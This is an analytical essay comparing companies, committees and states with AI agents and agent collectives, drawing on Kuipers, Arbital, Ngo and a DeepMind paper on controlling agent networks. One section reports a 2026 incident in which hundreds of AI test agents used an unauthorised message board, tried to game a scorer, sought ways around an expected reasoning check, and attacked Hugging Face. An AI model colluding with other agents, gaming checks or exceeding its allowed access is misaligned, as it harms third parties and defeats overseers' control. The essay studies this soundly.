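In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, the computer scientist Kuipers (2012) considers the risk of robots taking over the world very small, but says we already live alongside intelligent artificial agents, by which he means corporations, unions, churches and governments. A leading AI textbook counts anything as an agent if we can view it as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A bakery chain does both through its staff and tills. Kuipers adds that a company has knowledge, some of it in databases and memos but most in its members' minds and skills. The company reasons when its members check a proposal against its goals before anyone acts on it.

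Kuipers also thinks that competition gives companies a drive to survive, which a robot may or may not have. Companies have no fixed lifespan, so they can accumulate wealth for much longer than a person can, and they may use it to influence the laws meant to restrain them. He thinks the danger to humans is subjugation, like that of the dairy cow, rather than extinction. He doesn't think this is inevitable, partly because directors may legally consider people other than shareholders if they can justify it by the shareholders' long-term interests.

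Kuipers argues that a large company is a different agent from even its most powerful member, citing Apple, which forced out its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. He says that a tiny corporation's agency, by contrast, is effectively indistinguishable from that of its creators. Jobs's removal shows that he and Apple were not the same agent, but not that Apple was an agent in addition to the managers who opposed him. Three friends who run a company by majority vote could also force out the one who founded it. The deciding factor seems to be whether the group's decision procedure binds even its strongest member, which can be true of a small group too.

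A company can need revenue without aiming at profit. Later versions of the claim often rely on the argument that a company needs revenue as an animal needs food, so the pursuit of profit is built into it, whatever its managers intend. But most people don't live in order to eat, though they need food, and a charity needs revenue to pay its bills even though profit isn't its aim.

Some people who accept the comparison between companies and AI conclude that companies are as much of a threat as a hostile AI. Others conclude that there is little reason to fear AI, because companies have made people much richer without killing everyone, or that we could control AI with the methods we use on companies.

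### What a company can't do

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, a page from an online reference work on AI safety, rejects the strong form of the comparison. A superintelligence would be far better than people at almost every intellectual task, while a company is far better only at tasks it can divide among many people. Boeing can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if Microsoft had needed to win at the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little more than find its best player. Arbital also mentions Garry Kasparov's chess win over a team of people from around the world, who voted on their moves over the internet.

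Collecting ideas from more people helps, but with diminishing returns. Suppose the quality of people's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. If a company asks ten people, the best idea will have an average quality of about 131. With a hundred people it is about 150, and with a thousand about 165. Even these figures assume that people think independently and that managers can recognise the best idea. In 2016 a commentator took one of the program AlphaGo's moves against the Go champion Lee Sedol for a mistake, but AlphaGo went on to win the game. In a company of human players, someone might have suggested that move, but the others would probably have rejected it.

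A company also can't think faster than its members. A thousand clerks can quickly add up a long list of numbers by taking a part each, but they can't speed up a forecast in which each day's figure depends on the previous day's. A company may therefore do a huge amount of work and still react slowly, which gives governments time to respond. An AI might both work on a large scale and react quickly. Arbital adds that it could copy itself and improve its own basic ways of thinking, whereas a company can't redesign its employees' brains.

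Finally, a company consists of people, who may refuse to do what it needs. Arbital observes that even tobacco companies employ only humans, who might balk at a plan to turn them into paperclips. Managers also have their own interests. A manager who had a rival firm's chief executive murdered might increase the company's profits but could go to prison.

These replies count against the claim that companies are superintelligences, though they apply less to a company that has handed much of its work to AI. A company might still resemble an AI system in one important respect, so it is better to compare them one feature at a time.

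### An optimiser with the wrong goal

The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it would use up everything within reach, including people, to make them. A human group would resemble it only if all the group's choices served a coherent goal that differed from its members' own goals.

Hiring committees can be quite coherent because they have only one task. If a committee votes on each premise separately, rather than on the candidate, it may appoint someone most of its members oppose. Its goal is still close to its members' goals, since they all want a good colleague. A couple may keep pursuing a goal after one partner loses interest in it, but probably not for long if both come to want the opposite.

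A company can pursue a goal that many of its employees don't care about, and the law may even stop its directors from changing that goal. Kuipers quotes a 1919 Michigan Supreme Court ruling that directors may choose how to make a profit for stockholders but may not change that end. However, companies are less coherent than the ruling suggests, because their departments pursue different goals. Arbital also argues that neither companies nor individual people satisfy the assumptions of the theorems showing that an agent must consistently maximise one quantity.

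A state can pursue goals further from what its members want than a company can, because it can force them to take part, but it still needs enough of them to cooperate. In 1917, after a failed offensive, soldiers in dozens of French divisions refused to attack, and their new commander put off further large offensives. A paperclip maximiser has no members who could refuse. Companies and states therefore show how a group's goal can drift some way from what its members want, but no human group is a good model of a case as extreme as the paperclip maximiser.

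### A system that is hard to stop

A system is harder to stop if it keeps going after losing individual people or parts, and if it has its own resources. Small groups usually have neither advantage. A couple ends when one partner leaves, and a university can stop a hiring committee by withdrawing the post. A company can replace everyone in it, and the law protects its property from its owners' creditors.

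A company is easier to stop than its wealth might suggest. Authorities can identify and find its directors, a court can freeze its bank accounts, and few employees would risk prison to keep it going. According to Arbital, companies sometimes act as if they wished to survive, and sometimes as if their executives were lazy in the face of competition. States are harder to stop because they have armies and no higher authority can close them down.

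*Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), proposes giving AI agents some of the features that make companies easier to control. Each agent would have an unforgeable identity linked to a legally identified owner. Automatic controls would slow or halt agents if, for example, the number of transactions among them rose suddenly. The paper also points out that an agent may have delegated part of its work before someone stops it, so overseers would need to track the agents it delegated to. Courts face a similar problem when they close a company whose directors have already moved the business to another one.

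Companies and states are the best human comparisons for AI systems. But regulators may have months to deal with a company, and far less time with an AI system that can copy itself.

### Many AI agents acting as one

Researchers use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for an AI system that could do any intellectual task that people routinely do. In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo (2020) expects that developers would copy a single AGI many times to get more work done, and connect the copies so they could share what they learned. If the copies cooperated, it might be useful to think of the collective as one AGI.

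*AGIs as collectives* distinguishes a collective of AGIs from a single AGI whose parts developers have trained together, and from a network of AI services that each do a narrow task. Members of a collective are fairly similar, and each is generally intelligent, so they can take on different roles. This makes them more like committee members than the organs of a body. The collective can also change how its members work together, much as people find it easier to change how they run a meeting than how their brains work.

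Giving a collective new goals may be difficult. If its members have learned separately, trainers may not be able to tell which of them deserves credit for a joint success. An agent that starts learning a useful skill may also get in the others' way at first. If the group's reward falls as a result, the agent learns to stop trying.

Ngo thinks a collective of AIs would probably be less goal-directed than an equally intelligent single AGI, because its members may want different things. But competition among the members could still push the group towards dangerous behaviour, just as competition between companies makes humans more dangerous to chimpanzees. Companies can harm chimpanzees without forming one larger agent, so a collective of AIs could be dangerous even if it had no goals as a group.

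In a comment on Ngo's essay, Donald Hobson doubts that the boundary between one AI and many is clear. One way he suggests to make it clearer is to imagine cutting all the cables between two sets of computers and ask whether both sides would still behave as if they were optimising something. Two members of a hiring committee would each still have goals if we separated them, but the kitchen robot's camera and wheels would not.

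Tomašev and colleagues describe how general intelligence might first appear in a network of agents that aren't generally intelligent individually. They call this a patchwork AGI. For example, four agents might produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One agent asks a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends, then combines their results.

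They think such agents could form group agents, as people do when they form corporations, and they cite List and Pettit. Alternatively, the agents could trade in a market, where prices coordinate their work. This difference matters because a market can supply a city with bread without having that as its goal. One sign of a patchwork AGI, they suggest, would be that a network regularly solved problems none of its members could solve alone. That is evidence of competence, but even a very competent network might have no goals as a whole. Another sign they suggest is the emergence of stable, closely connected groups of agents within the network. It would be easier to argue that one of these was a group agent, especially if its members had an accepted way of deciding what to do.

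To act as one, a set of agents needs a decision procedure, and relevant information has to reach whoever makes the decisions. Small human groups may be the best model for how AI agents would do this, even when there are a thousand of them. A company of four thousand people needs layers of managers because no one can talk to everyone. Tomašev and colleagues point out that AI agents can exchange information very quickly, and one coordinator could in principle deal with all of them directly. Copies of the same model may also have fewer conflicting goals than a company's employees.

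If so, they may also have some of a committee's problems. Agents that vote on connected questions can reach contradictory conclusions as a group even if each agent is consistent, since the impossibility theorem doesn't depend on the voters being human. Information that only one agent has might never reach the others. Using copies could also make some mistakes harder to notice. If three copies of Ada read the same application, they will probably make the same mistakes, and their agreement could make them too confident.

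### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is a real test case. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of AI agents tasks that tested their hacking skills, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI.

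Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. According to Wijk and colleagues, these agents shared the objective of getting the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. The attack grew out of this effort. Greenblatt (2026) reports, in a summary with the same title, that the agents' most common reason for joining was to find out how the scorer worked. But a goal that many agents have isn't necessarily a goal of the group, just as getting home by six isn't a goal of a hiring committee even if all its members want to.

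Some agents were willing to risk failing their own tasks to get information for what they called the "collective". This is better evidence of a group goal, because an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do it. But other agents recruited some of these volunteers by arguing that the volunteers had already spoiled their own chances of passing. A volunteer who believed this had little to lose, so its cooperation is weaker evidence of internal robustness.

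The agents also shared a belief that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and they spent days looking for ways around this. OpenAI hadn't implemented such a check, but the belief still explains much of what hundreds of agents did.

It's less clear that the agents had a way of deciding as a group. The one that started the main message board passed its work to another with a larger budget, which became an important coordinator. While active, this coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator. The agents also developed conventions for saying who owned a piece of work and for pausing or vetoing an action. These helped them avoid interfering with each other, though Wijk and colleagues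 say coordination sometimes broke down into conflict.

The turn to Hugging Face looks less like a group decision. After one agent found a weakness and another confirmed it, hundreds of agents abandoned other projects to join in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent soon took part. One internal OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity, so similarity alone may explain why the agents reacted the same way, much as people in a park may all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain without having decided anything together.

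The group didn't last long either. Early on 12 July many agents' runs ended, including those of every central coordinator of the attack that investigators had identified. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, partly because it had produced nothing useful about the scorer.

In Collins's terms, the 700 attackers seem closer to a coalition than to a collective, since they had a common goal and were disposed to work together but had no clear procedure that bound them all. The agents working under the main coordinator are better candidates for a group agent, because they had a common goal, shared information, and often accepted the coordinator's assignments. The nearest human comparison may be volunteers after a flood, when several people hand out jobs and nobody is in charge of everyone. This judgment is tentative because the investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily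 on AI tools to read the records, and they describe those tools as often unreliable.

### Legal personhood for groups and AI systems

Two recent papers compare group agents with AI systems more generally. One of them, *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025), calls group agents and AI systems "different examples of a similar phenomenon". List thinks that a system has free will if we have good explanatory reasons to see it as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives and control its actions. It has this control if its intentions make a difference to what it does, meaning that it wouldn't act without the intention and would act if it had the same intention in similar circumstances.

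We can apply this test to the hiring committee's decision to hold interviews in May. If the members would have turned up then anyway, the decision made no difference. But if they came because of the decision, and would still have come had their private preferences been slightly different, the decision controlled what they did. We could use the same test to check whether a set of AI agents was following a joint plan or only reacting to the same news.

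List mentions legal status only as one of several questions that AI raises, and his comparison is not by itself a reason to make AI systems legal persons.

Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, classifies agents as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight kinds of agent. A company is the standard example of a collective, legal, non-human agent, a category he considers conventional. He calls it controversial to say that an AI system could be an individual legal agent.

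Fourie distinguishes legal personhood, the capacity to have rights or duties, from legal agency, the ability to create or change them by acting. A newborn, for example, is a legal person who can own a house but can't sell it. Kuipers had proposed calling a company a "legal agent" because he found "legal person" misleading, but in Fourie's terms a company is both.

Fourie suggests that we might consider legal agency for an AI system if it persistently acts in ways that we can't adequately trace to a particular human decision. Its developers and owners would still be responsible too. He leaves open what duties the system would have and how anyone would hold it to them.

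A company can pay compensation because it owns property. If a court fined an AI system that owned nothing, nobody would pay, and the developer might try to blame the system, much as a parent company might blame a subsidiary with no assets. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents deposit a bond before taking on high-risk tasks and lose it if they act maliciously or negligently. The bond would provide some money for victims. Every agent would also have an identified owner, so the agents wouldn't need to be legal persons.

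Fourie's categories fit collectives of AI agents less well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would presumably count as collective and non-human, like the bakery chain. But they had no charter or recognised property, so anyone wanting compensation would have had to seek it from OpenAI or another legal person.

### The features of five kinds of group

The table compares five kinds of human group on features relevant to AI. The entries are rough judgments about typical cases and don't come from a published study. The last row lists what each group may be most useful for understanding about AI.

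| | Couple | Committee | Team | Company | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent goal | On some matters | Usually, because it has a limited task | Usually, while the task lasts | Partly, because departments want different things | Partly, because parties and ministries want different things |
| Goal that differs from its members' goals | Seldom for long | Sometimes, but not by much | Seldom by much | Often, until too many people refuse or leave | Often, because it can compel people |
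| Survival when members leave | No | Yes, if someone appoints new members | Often, but it may lose skill | Yes, though many companies fail early | Yes, usually for generations |
| Resources of its own | Few, apart from the partners' own | Very few | Some equipment, often borrowed | Property and money | Taxes, territory and armed force |
| Decision procedure | Conversation, with no way to break a tie | Conversation and votes | Conversation, a leader or routine | Formal rules and managers | Laws and public offices |
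| Shared information | Easy to share, but partners may leave things unsaid | Easy to share, if members speak up | Good for the task in hand | Spread across departments | Spread across many institutions |
| Most useful comparison | Two AI agents that have to agree | Several AI agents making a joint decision | AI agents dividing up a task | A system with its own resources that is hard to stop | A system that can resist attempts to stop it |
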